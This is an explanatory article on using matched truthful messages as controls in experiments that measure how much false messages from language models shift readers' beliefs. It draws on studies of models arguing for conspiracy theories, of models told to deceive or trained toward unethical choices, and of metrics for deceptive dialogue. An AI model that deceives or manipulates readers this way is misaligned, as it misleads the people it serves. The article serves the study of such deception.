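# Matched truthful messages as controls in AI deception experiments

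## What is a matched truthful message, and why does a deception experiment need one?

A matched truthful message is an honest version of a false message that keeps the original's length, fluency, confidence and style as closely as possible. Researchers can use it as a control, or comparison condition, in experiments that measure how much a false message from a language model changes what a reader believes. A model's messages are often fluent and confident whether they are true or false, and readers may respond to those qualities regardless of what the message asserts. Unless the experiment holds these qualities fixed, researchers cannot tell how much of a change in belief comes from the falsehood.

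### The basic experiment

The basic experiment needs a sender, a message and a receiver. The sender is usually a large language model, and the receiver is the person or model whose belief the researcher measures. The receiver rates how likely a claim is to be true, often on a scale from 0 to 100, then reads the message and rates the claim again. The second rating minus the first is the belief shift.

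*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind on 3,996 Americans, with conversations instead of single messages. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 when it argued against it.

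The receiver can also be a model. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a language model rates a claim on a seven-point scale and then answers a request for practical help in a situation where the claim applies. The second step tests whether the model also acts on a false claim that it reports believing.

In these experiments, deception means producing a false belief in the receiver. This is close to the dictionary definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) records the main objection to it, which is that it covers people who mislead others by accident. Many philosophers use the word only for intentional cases. The broad sense suits an experiment that measures only the receiver, but it doesn't distinguish the sender's lies from its mistakes. A sender lies when it states something it had reason to think false, whereas a false statement it had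 reason to think true is a mistake.

A trusting reader ends up equally wrong whether the sender lied or made a mistake, so the shift in the reader's belief can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the sender. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, uses a record of the model's actions and the information it received. If a tool returns corrupted data and the model had no reason to notice, repeating the data does not count as deception.

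Evidence that a model intends to deceive is often hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what the model takes to be true, in which case its statement is better thought of as honest. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone. Many belief experiments avoid the problem by telling the sender to argue for something false, so the intent comes from the researcher.

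### A bridge inspection, with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes to the residents of a town about a local bridge. One group's belief in the false claim "the bridge was inspected this year" starts at 50, meaning they have no idea either way. A false message asserting the inspection moves them to 72. A second group, also starting at 50, reads a matched message that states the truth and moves to 30.

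The false message moved its readers' belief 22 points, and the truthful message moved its readers' belief 20 points in the opposite direction. A confident, well-written note about the bridge seems to move belief about 20 points whichever side it takes, so most of the 22 is ordinary persuasion. That leaves 2 points attributable to the falsehood, provided that belief moves down from 50 as easily as it moves up (an assumption the formal account of the effect has to examine). A researcher who had run only the first group might well have attributed all 22 points to deception. The false message still did damage, since its readers finished 22 points further from the truth.

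The first experiment by Costello and colleagues had a result similar to the bridge example. The effects of arguing for and against the theories differed by about 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to 4.01, so the researchers could not detect an advantage for either side. But they did not match the conversations, and an automated fact-check rated 11.8% of the claims made against the theories as false, compared with 26.5% of the claims made for them. The result suggests that most of the effect comes from persuasion itself, but it doesn't establish how much the false content adds.

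### Controls, from loose to strict

A matched truthful message is the strictest of five controls a researcher might choose. The table applies each to the bridge experiment.

| Control | What the comparison group gets | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing between the two ratings | Drift in opinion; the effect of rating a claim twice |
| Unrelated message | A text on some other subject | Also the effect of reading any text, or of dealing with an AI |
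| Bare label | "True" or "false", without reasons | Also the effect of hearing a verdict |
| Freely written honest message | An honest text about the bridge, written from scratch | Also the effect of getting any argument or detail about the bridge |
| Matched truthful message | The false text with the facts put right and the rest kept | Also length, fluency, confidence and style, as far as the match succeeds |

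Comparing people who read a message with people who read nothing shows only whether the message had an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who read no article agreed with a thesis, compared with 47% of those who read a propaganda article written by humans. This comparison doesn't show whether the article's false content, its prose or its mere presence caused the difference.

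An unrelated message controls for the effect of receiving any message at all. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2022) say such texts help account for "nonspecific effects", the effects of incidental features of an experiment. They found that researchers use these texts inconsistently, and they recommend averaging over many of them when nobody knows which incidental effects matter. These effects appear small in research on conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues did not include a no-conversation group because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked with an AI about something else.

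The choice of control can change the measured effect a good deal. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI dialogues meant to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The dialogues lowered belief in a cover-up by 6.96 points on a 100-point scale compared with an irrelevant dialogue, but by only 3.20 points compared with a plain list of information. In a second experiment, after the killing of Charlie Kirk, the two reductions were closer, at 7.46 and 5.92 points.

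The bare label doesn't quite fit the ranking, because it also helps measure what reasons add to a verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed participants' beliefs more than either deceptive labels or honest explanations did.

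Telling a model to be truthful and letting it write freely is an easy way to produce an honest message to compare with a false one, but the instruction changes more than the facts. When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments for conspiracy theories, it raised belief in them by 4.55 points, down from 11.9 without the instruction. But under the instruction the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations, often arguing against it instead, and in those conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did argue for the theory, the effect was still 64% of its former size. So part of the gap came from the model changing sides, and the rest may reflect differences in emphasis or tone as well as in truth.

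Matching is meant to rule out those alternatives. Danry and colleagues matched their messages only partly. They compared their honest and deceptive explanations on word count, sentiment, reading grade and subjectivity, and found no statistical difference between the two sets. But individual pairs can still differ widely. In one of their printed examples, about a made-up Planned Parenthood event, the honest explanation only denies the story, in 15 words, while the deceptive one uses 30 words and supplies a bus tour, a campaign name and a city. A reader might well prefer the deceptive one for its detail alone.

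The honest version also has to be true, and this has to be checked separately. Another printed example has the two versions reversed. Its honest explanation is that an aircraft's black box is matte black, and its deceptive one is that the box is bright orange, which is the actual color of flight recorders.

### Two ways to score belief

A researcher can score a change in belief as movement towards the message's claim or as a change in distance from the truth. The two scores are equal for a false message about the bridge, whose readers moved 22 points towards its claim and 22 points further from the truth, which is 0 on the scale. The scores have opposite signs for the truthful message, because its readers moved 20 points towards its claim and 20 points closer to the truth. The first score is suited to comparing how persuasive messages are, and the second shows whether readers ended up better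 or worse informed.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported both kinds of score in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants chose between two answers to each quiz question while a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. On those figures alone, truthful arguments look far more persuasive.

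However, people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the questions right, so a truthful persuader was usually arguing for the answer people would have chosen anyway. This largely explains the apparent advantage of truth. Compared with that control group, Claude's truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1.

For longer exchanges, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned these ideas into formulas. In their experiments one language model talks to another, for instance as a house seller to a buyer. The facts form a list φ of features that are either true (1) or false (0), such as whether the house has a garage. After each of the sender's *n* turns, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs *b* about the same features. Two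 of the measures use those estimates:

- Deceptive regret = (1/*n*) × the sum over all turns of |*b*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁|
- Belief misalignment = (1/*n*) × (|φ − *b*ₙ| − |φ − *b*₀|)

The bars mean that the differences on all features are added as positive numbers, so deceptive regret measures how much belief moved in any direction. Belief misalignment is the listener's distance from the truth at the end minus the distance at the start, so it is negative when the listener has moved closer to the truth. With belief in the bridge inspection written as a fraction, the false and truthful messages have nearly the same regret, 0.22 and 0.20, but their misalignment scores are +0.22 and −0.20.

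In the paper's worked example of the same failure, an honest seller describes a house to a buyer who starts with two wrong beliefs out of five and ends with none. Misalignment is −0.667, as it should be, but regret is 2, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 2.5 in that task, so the honest seller looks like a deceiver. The paper attributes this to the buyer's poor starting beliefs, since an honest speaker has to move a listener more when the listener starts further from the truth. Regret is also inflated because it counts every change in the buyer's estimated beliefs, including temporary ones. Only two of the six changes were corrections, and the other four came from beliefs that flipped and then flipped back.

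The weaknesses they list for belief misalignment come from the listener. The measure can overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker's intent or reads too much into a minor cue, and understate it when a sceptical listener won't change their beliefs. They consider their simulated listeners rational enough to avoid this. Of the five measures they tested, misalignment also agreed best with human judgement. Its correlation was 0.788, against 0.738 for regret, though that is a small gap on 60 rated dialogues.

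*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used "regret" in a rather different sense, for what a listener loses compared with acting on their prior beliefs. Under that definition, a speaker deceives if the listener would have done better without the conversation, which is the no-message control in mathematical form. Belief misalignment uses the same baseline, since it compares listeners' beliefs after the message with their beliefs before it. Its score of +0.22 for the false bridge message therefore includes all the ordinary persuasion that was in the raw shift of 22, and the researcher still needs to compare it with the score of a matched truthful message.

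Telling a model to be honest does not reliably produce a matched truthful message. Abdulhai and colleagues told models playing a house seller to be truthful, then measured their misalignment on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model from Google's Gemma family scored 0.33. A Llama model scored 0.75, higher than the 0.49 of a smaller Llama model that was not told to be truthful.

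## What does the difference between a false message and its truthful variant measure?

In the invented bridge experiment, readers of the false message finished at 72 and readers of the truthful message at 30. To say that the false message caused this gap is to say something about what the same readers would have believed after the other message. A resident who read the false message and finished at 72 might have finished at 30 after the truthful one, or at 60, or at 72 all the same. Statisticians call the two beliefs, one after each message, the resident's potential outcomes. The effect on that resident is the difference between them, and no experiment observes it directly, because each resident reads only one message. Handing over the other message afterwards doesn't help, since the resident has by then read the first. (A language model is an easier subject. The researcher can delete the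 conversation and start again, although the model's ratings may vary from run to run.)

Random assignment avoids this problem for averages. If chance decides who reads which message, the two groups should be alike on average, so the difference between their final beliefs estimates the average effect. For the bridge, that difference is 72 − 30 = 42 points. Comparing the sizes of the two shifts gave 2 points, which is also correct but measures something different.

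The experiment also has a missing text. A false message has no truthful counterpart until somebody writes one. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, faced this problem when they studied reward models, which score the answers of other models. They write a text as *Y*(*W*, *Z*, *ξ*). *W* is the property under study, *Z* is whatever a rewrite always leaves alone, such as the topic, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is whatever a rewrite may disturb, such as grammar or typos. In a deception experiment, *W* is 1 for a false message and 0 for a truthful one. With *B* for the receiver's belief after reading, the quantity the researcher wants is:

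Effect of falsity = average of [*B*(*Y*(1, *Z*, *ξ*)) − *B*(*Y*(0, *Z*, *ξ*))]

The average runs over receivers and messages. Perfect matching means that *Z* and *ξ* are the same in both terms. A real rewrite also changes *ξ*, so the measured difference includes the effect of that change. Reber and colleagues try to cancel this error by rewriting each text twice.

The answer also depends on which messages go into the average. A researcher can correct false messages or falsify honest ones. Reber and colleagues point out that the two averages can differ substantially and that there is no general reason to expect them to agree. For example, correcting an elaborate story about an inspection differs from adding an error to a dull notice about road closures. To measure how a model's actual false messages affected readers, a researcher should start with those messages and correct them.

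### Falsehood as it comes, and falsehood by itself

A researcher could instead collect a few hundred false messages and a few hundred true ones, without rewriting any, and assign readers to them at random. This would measure the causal effect of falsehood together with everything that tends to come with it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, call this the natural effect of an attribute. Their example is optimism, which usually comes with positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimistic writing includes some of the effect of positive emotion. They chose to study natural effects because it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would mean. A natural effect depends on the body of text studied, and in their data on hateful comments, effects differed significantly between Reddit and another social network, Gab.

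*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, defines the alternative. One of its examples is the effect of factual inaccuracy on readers' beliefs. Machine-written texts with errors may also be inflammatory, and an estimate that ignores tone attributes part of the tone's effect to the errors. The isolated causal effect is the effect of changing one part of a text, averaged over variations of the rest, with the same mix of variations on both sides of the comparison. It uses the formula above, but the researcher also has to state which mix of *Z* and *ξ* the average covers.

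Suppose, again with invented numbers, that false content raises belief by 4 points and an inflammatory tone raises it by 10. If 80% of the false messages but only 30% of the true ones are inflammatory, the natural effect of falsehood is 4 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 9 points, while its isolated effect is 4. A researcher who wanted the isolated effect but never recorded tone would report 9, and the extra 5 points would be omitted-variable bias.

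With existing texts, the usual remedy is to describe everything else in each message and compare messages that are alike in those respects. But nobody can describe everything else in a text. Researchers have to use a summary, such as counts of certain kinds of words, or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

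Bias ≤ *σ* × *ν* × *C*₁ × *C*₂

The term *σ* is large when the summary predicts readers' responses badly. The term *ν* is large when the summary almost determines which texts have the attribute, because the adjustment then depends heavily on the few texts that differ from what the summary predicts. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the researcher's guesses at how much the omitted features matter for readers' responses and for the presence of the attribute, respectively. A more detailed summary tends to lower *σ* but raise *ν*, so adding detail helps only up to a point.

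Lin and colleagues tried the method on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where they knew the true effect. Their estimates came closer to it as they increased the number of word categories used to describe the reviews from two to nine. The results were much less clear for real Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, where a clinical trial supplied the true effect. Every 95% confidence interval included both that effect and zero.

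Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, describe the extreme case, in which an embedding is good enough to predict perfectly whether a text has the attribute, so texts with the attribute have no comparable texts without it. They remove the information about the attribute from the embedding before adjusting for the information that remains.

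Matched messages deal with the problem earlier, at the writing stage. If every false message has a matched truthful one, every combination of topic, tone and length occurs in both groups, and the researcher needs no summary of the text to find comparable cases. Matching can't do this for the message's conclusion, though. If the town did not inspect its bridge, an honest message that answers the question has to state that it didn't.

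### Which conclusion should the truthful variant support?

The instruction "make the message true" is therefore incomplete. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem in tests that change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and record whether a model's answer changes. A researcher can swap the pronouns or state the gender outright. If those edits have different effects, "the effect of gender" has no definite value until the researcher specifies the edit. Yang and colleagues list three responses from the literature on causal inference: specify the edit more tightly, show that the result is stable across versions, or accept an average over versions. Averaging makes little sense for truthful variants, because the two main kinds shift belief in opposite directions.

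An opposing variant asserts the true answer, as the truthful bridge message did. The 42-point difference measures how receiving the false message instead of the true one affected readers' beliefs, which is what someone assessing harm would want to know. It does not isolate the effect of falsity, because the two messages also had different conclusions. Two opinion columns on opposite sides of a question could leave their readers 42 points apart even if neither contained a false sentence.

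Comparing the sizes of the shifts, 22 and 20, removes the effect of the conclusion only if belief moves down as easily as it moves up. To see how much depends on this, suppose three influences simply add together. Let *a* be a drift towards believing in the inspection that any message on the subject produces, perhaps because people take the mention of an inspection as a sign that there was one. Let *p* be the push that any competent message gives towards its own conclusion, and *d* the extra push from falsehood. Then:

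- False message: *a* + *p* + *d* = 22
- Truthful message: *a* − *p* = −20

Adding the two lines gives 2*a* + *d* = 2. With no drift, the effect of falsehood is 2 points, as before. It is zero if the drift is 1 point upwards, and 8 points if the drift is 3 points downwards. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Costello and colleagues' comparison of arguments for and against conspiracy theories needs the same assumption about drift before it can be used to measure the effect of falsehood. The rating scale can also create an asymmetry, since a reader who starts at 80 can move up by only 20 points but down by 80.

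A same-conclusion variant avoids the assumption. It still argues that the town inspected the bridge, but uses only true statements. For example, it might say that county rules require an inspection every year and that a crew in county vests spent two days on the bridge in May, without mentioning that the crew was painting the railings. Suppose its readers finish at 64. Both messages push belief upwards, so any drift cancels, and the remaining 8-point difference measures how much more a sender set on this conclusion can move readers when free to invent evidence.

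However, the two messages cite different evidence. An invented inspection report is stronger support than a crew of painters, so some of the 8 points may reflect the strength of the evidence rather than its falsity. The gap also depends on which true facts are available. If a council member had publicly but wrongly announced that the inspection was done, an honest message could report the announcement and might well persuade as many people as the invented report. Also, each sentence of the truthful variant is honest, but the message as a whole misleads, leaving its readers 14 points further from the truth than they began. Costello and colleagues came close to this design when they instructed a model to argue for a conspiracy theory using accurate arguments, though the conversations were not matched for wording.

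### The same words, true in one town and false in another

Measuring *d* without changing either the conclusion or the evidence requires keeping the whole message the same and changing the facts. For example, residents of two towns could receive the same notice saying that their town's bridge was inspected this year, when only one town did the inspection. The notice would be true in one town and false in the other, so the true and false messages would match perfectly.

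If the residents know nothing else about their bridge, they have the same information in both towns, so they must respond in the same way on average. If the notice moves belief from 50 to 72 in one town, it does the same in the other, and the effect of falsity on belief is zero. The residents' accuracy does differ, because they finish 28 points from the truth in the town with the inspection and 72 points from it in the other.

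In economists' sender-receiver games, a sender knows a hidden fact, or state, and a receiver has only the sender's message. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie by comparing the message's accepted meaning with the state, so the same sentence can be a lie in one state and true in another. But the receiver's belief depends only on the message. Abdulhai and colleagues make a similar assumption in their dialogue experiments when they estimate what a conversation is worth to the listener. They assume the listener takes anything the speaker says about a feature of the house to be true with a fixed probability, 1 − *ε*, whether or not the house has the feature.

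In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models each choose between two actions, A and B, and then write to another player who couldn't see the choice. The message "I've decided to choose B" was true if the model had chosen B and false if it had chosen A, but the other player read the same words either way. In a second condition, the other player had already moved before the message arrived, so the message couldn't affect the outcome.

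Human receivers behave roughly as the theory requires in a game devised by the economist Uri Gneezy. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, repeated the game with 285 pairs of people. The sender knew what two options would pay and sent one of two messages, either "Option A will earn you more money than Option B" or the reverse. The receiver then chose an option and never learned what the other would have paid. Option A was always better for the receiver, by €1 in one version and €10 in two others, and the share of senders who lied ranged from 35% to 59%. Receivers, who knew none of this, followed the message in 67%, 75% and 74% of cases, with no significant difference between versions. Sutter remarks that a difference would have been worrying because all receivers had the same information.

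The identical-words case limits what "caused by the false content" can mean. Readers who can't check a claim can't tell that it is false, so its falsity can't affect them. If a false message and its truthful variant produce different beliefs in these readers, the cause must be something in the words, and if the wording is well matched, it is the claims themselves. Falsity matters to the sender, who can make more claims when not limited to true ones, and to the assessment of the result, because it determines whether a change in belief moved the reader towards the truth or away from it.

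In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) distinguish the effect of a property the writer intends from the effect of the property the reader perceives. They show that a researcher can estimate the first from the second if, among other conditions, the reader perceives what the writer intended. That condition is reasonable for most properties of language, such as politeness in a letter of complaint, but it fails for a successful lie, because the writer intends a falsehood and the reader perceives a truth. The two effects may then have opposite signs, since a false claim can raise belief, while a claim that readers recognise as false will probably lower it.

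How a message affects a receiver's belief also depends on what the receiver makes of the sender. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave language models a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff that rewarded them if the receiver's estimate was too high by a set amount. The models mostly reported the true number plus that amount, so when the amount was 0.12, a true value of 0.50 was reported as 0.62. A receiver who took the report at face value would have been wrong by 0.12, but one who had learned the pattern could subtract 0.12 and recover the true value, so the exaggeration would gain the sender nothing. Sobel gives the everyday example of a letter of recommendation whose inflated praise everyone discounts, and counts it as a lie that does not deceive. Distrust can also reverse a message's effect. Between 25% and 32% of Sutter's senders told the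 truth while expecting the receiver to do the opposite.

Sobel's definition of deception compares a message with others the sender could have sent, not with what the receiver believed beforehand, so an honest alternative, such as the matched variant, is part of the definition. Roughly, a message deceives if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the belief after the deceptive message must be a mixture of the belief after the other message and some belief in which the truth has zero probability. The bridge messages fit this definition. Readers give the truth (no inspection) a probability of 0.70 after the truthful message and 0.28, which is 0.4 × 0.70, after the false one. Their belief after the false message is therefore a mixture with 40% weight on the better-informed belief and 60% weight on certainty that an inspection took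 place.

### Receivers who know something already

Few real receivers are completely uninformed. The quiz-takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues already knew most of the answers, and a language model's training data covers most public facts. Because such receivers have evidence that varies with the state of the world, the same words can affect them differently in the two towns.

The 2018 paper *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* notes that ordinary sender-receiver games in which messages don't directly affect payoffs treat deception as undetectable. It adds a detector that gives the receiver an imperfect signal of whether the message is honest, and the receiver combines this signal with the message.

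In the bridge example, an inspection sticker can serve as the detector. Suppose that 60% of residents notice a sticker if the town inspected the bridge, and that 10% think they see one if it did not. Suppose also that residents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and that the notice is as strong evidence as before, enough to move a resident with no other evidence from 50 to 72. The average beliefs are then as follows.

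| | Before the notice | After the notice | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town that inspected its bridge (notice true) | 64 | 78 | 14 |
| Town that did not (notice false) | 36 | 57 | 21 |

The same words now leave readers 20 points less convinced where they are false, because fewer of those readers have seen a sticker. Yet the false notice shifts belief by more points. The notice multiplies every reader's odds by about 2.6, which moves a reader who is already fairly sure by fewer points on a 100-point scale. A researcher who reported only final beliefs would conclude that the true notice was more persuasive, and one who reported only shifts would conclude the opposite. Measuring the change in odds shows that the notice was equally persuasive in both towns.

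## Do length, fluency, confidence and style change belief by themselves?

Matching is useful only if receivers respond to the features it holds fixed. A researcher can test this by changing one feature of the wording, keeping the claim and its accuracy the same, and measuring whether belief changes. People and language models may respond differently, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

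### Length

Length is the easiest feature to measure, by counting words or tokens (the word fragments that models process). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied it in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people answers from three language models to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Every answer had nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence, and each participant saw only one version for a given question. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave the answer without reasons, in about nine words. The answer was the same in all nine versions, so its accuracy can't explain any difference in participants' estimates between versions.

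Steyvers and colleagues found that people rated answers as more likely to be right when the explanations were longer. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short explanations against none. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a random right answer above a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where 0.50 is guessing.

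However, the longer versions also contained more reasons. An explanation that cites conservation of momentum gives readers an argument that the bare answer lacks, even if they can't check it. Steyvers and colleagues think their participants were reading shallowly and using length as a cue. They cite peer-review research in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive despite containing no more information, which is closer to a test of length alone. Matching word count is therefore only a partial control, because two 100-word messages may give different numbers of reasons.

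The evidence cited for models is a study of "verbosity bias" in language models that choose between answers. This is weaker evidence about belief, because a model can choose the longer of two answers without believing it.

### Fluency

Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. Readability formulas estimate it from the length of words and sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text, so a low score means predictable prose. Researchers can also ask people how easy a text feels to read, which neither measure captures. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4* (2024), a model wrote an easier and a harder version of each of 100 excerpts, and a separate group of people rated all 300 texts. The harder versions were included to check that people didn't simply rate every rewrite as easier.

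In a classic experiment, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, the psychologists Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied the color of statements but not their wording. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Students judged statements true more often in highly visible colors, such as blue and red, than in fainter ones, such as yellow and light blue. Text color is not evidence about geography, so this is a clean test of whether fluency alone affects belief, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

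The effect of visual contrast on perceived truth may also be unreliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. Displaying every message in the same font and color avoids the problem either way.

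Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and it has a larger effect on judged truth, about half a standard deviation in an older meta-analysis. It has also been studied far more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Two messages of equal length are therefore poorly matched if one states its main claim once and the other states it three times.

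Word choice is closer to what varies between a model's messages. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, gave four short texts about the causes of climate change to 43 students who all believed that humans were the main cause. Two texts attributed climate change to humans and two to natural causes. Each text had a version with technical terms and a version with everyday words, but the claim itself was in plain language in every version. Students rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after reading.

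| Text | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the reader's beliefs, everyday words | 5.58 | 5.63 | +0.05 |
| Fits the reader's beliefs, technical words | 5.30 | 4.79 | −0.51 |
| Contradicts them, everyday words | 2.63 | 3.16 | +0.53 |
| Contradicts them, technical words | 2.88 | 2.95 | +0.07 |

Scharrer and colleagues concluded that easy wording helps only claims that readers already favor, because the final ratings differed significantly only for those. But the shifts in ratings suggest that it helps unwelcome claims too. Everyday words had an advantage of 0.56 points for welcome claims and 0.46 for unwelcome ones, which is 8 or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A sample of 43 is too small to settle which account is right, but under either one, wording alone changed belief in some claims.

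Easy wording seems to make false claims more persuasive too. In *Watch Out*, by Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler, 41 people without medical training read fictitious health claims, some with a warning label. Warnings lowered agreement, but the easy texts remained more persuasive than the difficult ones with or without a label, according to *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a later review of this research by Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025).

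These experiments are better evidence about fluency than the common finding that people fall for fluent falsehoods. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), for instance, 81 people rated fluent false texts at 6.28 and true ones at 5.78 when the texts had no labels, but the difference was not significant. This shows that readers could not tell the texts apart, but that could be due to either the false texts' fluency or their plausible content.

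### Confidence

A message's confidence is how certain it sounds. Researchers can measure it by counting hedges, such as "might" and "possibly", and boosters, such as "definitely". They can also record any probability the message states, or ask readers how sure the writer seems.

The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also provides the clearest evidence on confidence. Participants' estimates rose at each step as the models' wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" of an answer. The Bayes factor was over 100 for both steps with all three models, which is stronger evidence than Steyvers and colleagues found for long explanations over short ones.

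The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the argument too. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which undermines its own answer. The nine-word versions don't have this problem, since adding one word makes "I am sure that the answer is [A]" unsure. But the reported tests combine all lengths, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the phrase alone.

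Readers also have good reason to trust an unsure source less. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A sincere hedge is useful evidence, but a lying sender can choose whichever wording works best.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) studied deceptive answers in *Confidently Deceptive*. They asked models to report how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it, which the paper calls commitment. Human readers then saw two deceptive answers to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to influence them. In 37 of 47 comparisons, they chose the answer with the higher commitment score.

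This result can't be attributed to confidence alone. One answer in each pair came from the Qwen model and the other from a copy that the researchers had trained to prefer unethical choices, so the two could differ in many ways. One reader explained a choice by citing a clearer justification as well as a more assertive tone. A model's commitment score is also only a rough guide to how confident its answer sounds, since its correlation with readers' ratings of confidence was 0.32.

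The same paper has some evidence on models as receivers. Asad and colleagues showed three models their own deceptive answers in a fresh conversation, without the instructions that had produced them, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some of the original instructions told the model to make a falsehood appear honest, and others also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify. Adding the confidence instruction raised commitment in all nine combinations of model and test set, but it raised the probability that the models gave on rereading in only two of the nine, and by no more than 0.06.

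So the instruction made the models state more certainty when they wrote messages, but did little to make those messages more convincing when the models read them. That may be because the models could already answer many of the questions correctly. The instruction may also have changed the reported score more than the wording. A model reading another model's message about an unfamiliar bridge could well respond differently.

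### Style

Style covers the other features of how a message is written, mainly register (how formal or technical it is), tone and formatting. Researchers can measure it by counting headings, bullet points, technical terms or first-person pronouns, and by asking readers to rate formality or warmth. Varying style alone is difficult because changing a message's register usually changes its readability and often its detail.

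In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models rewrote scientific texts in a chain of about 100 steps, and people rated their trust in the first and last versions on a seven-point scale. Trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 for a hedged text and from 3.19 to 4.36 for an assertive one. Readers trusted the hedged original more than the assertive original, so added certainty is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Something else about the models' prose probably appealed to them. But so many rewrites can also change the content, and readers' intentions to act on the texts did not rise correspondingly.

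The effect of register can also vary in direction. Salzmann and colleagues found that 179 people rated animated research summaries as more credible in plain language than in the language of scientific abstracts. They also review experiments in which typical features of scientific writing, namely references and details of method, made a text more credible. A researcher therefore can't assume that the plainer message will be more credible and correct for that afterwards.

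Some differences in style may matter little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy. This doesn't rule out an effect on belief, since confidence could have been equally well calibrated in all four groups even if one group trusted the model more.

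Language models may respond to style in ways that people don't. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked models to judge whether the writers of short arguments were being deceptive. The models cited personal opinions and factual correctness as signs of honesty. These stated reasons may not be what produced the judgements, and judging a writer's sincerity differs from believing a claim. Still, the result is a good reason to give both messages the same amount of "I think" and "in my view" when the receiver is a model.

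### Do false and honest messages differ if nobody matches them?

Psychological theories predict that liars write less and use simpler sentences, because lying is supposed to be mentally demanding. They also predict that liars avoid checkable details and hedge more to protect themselves.

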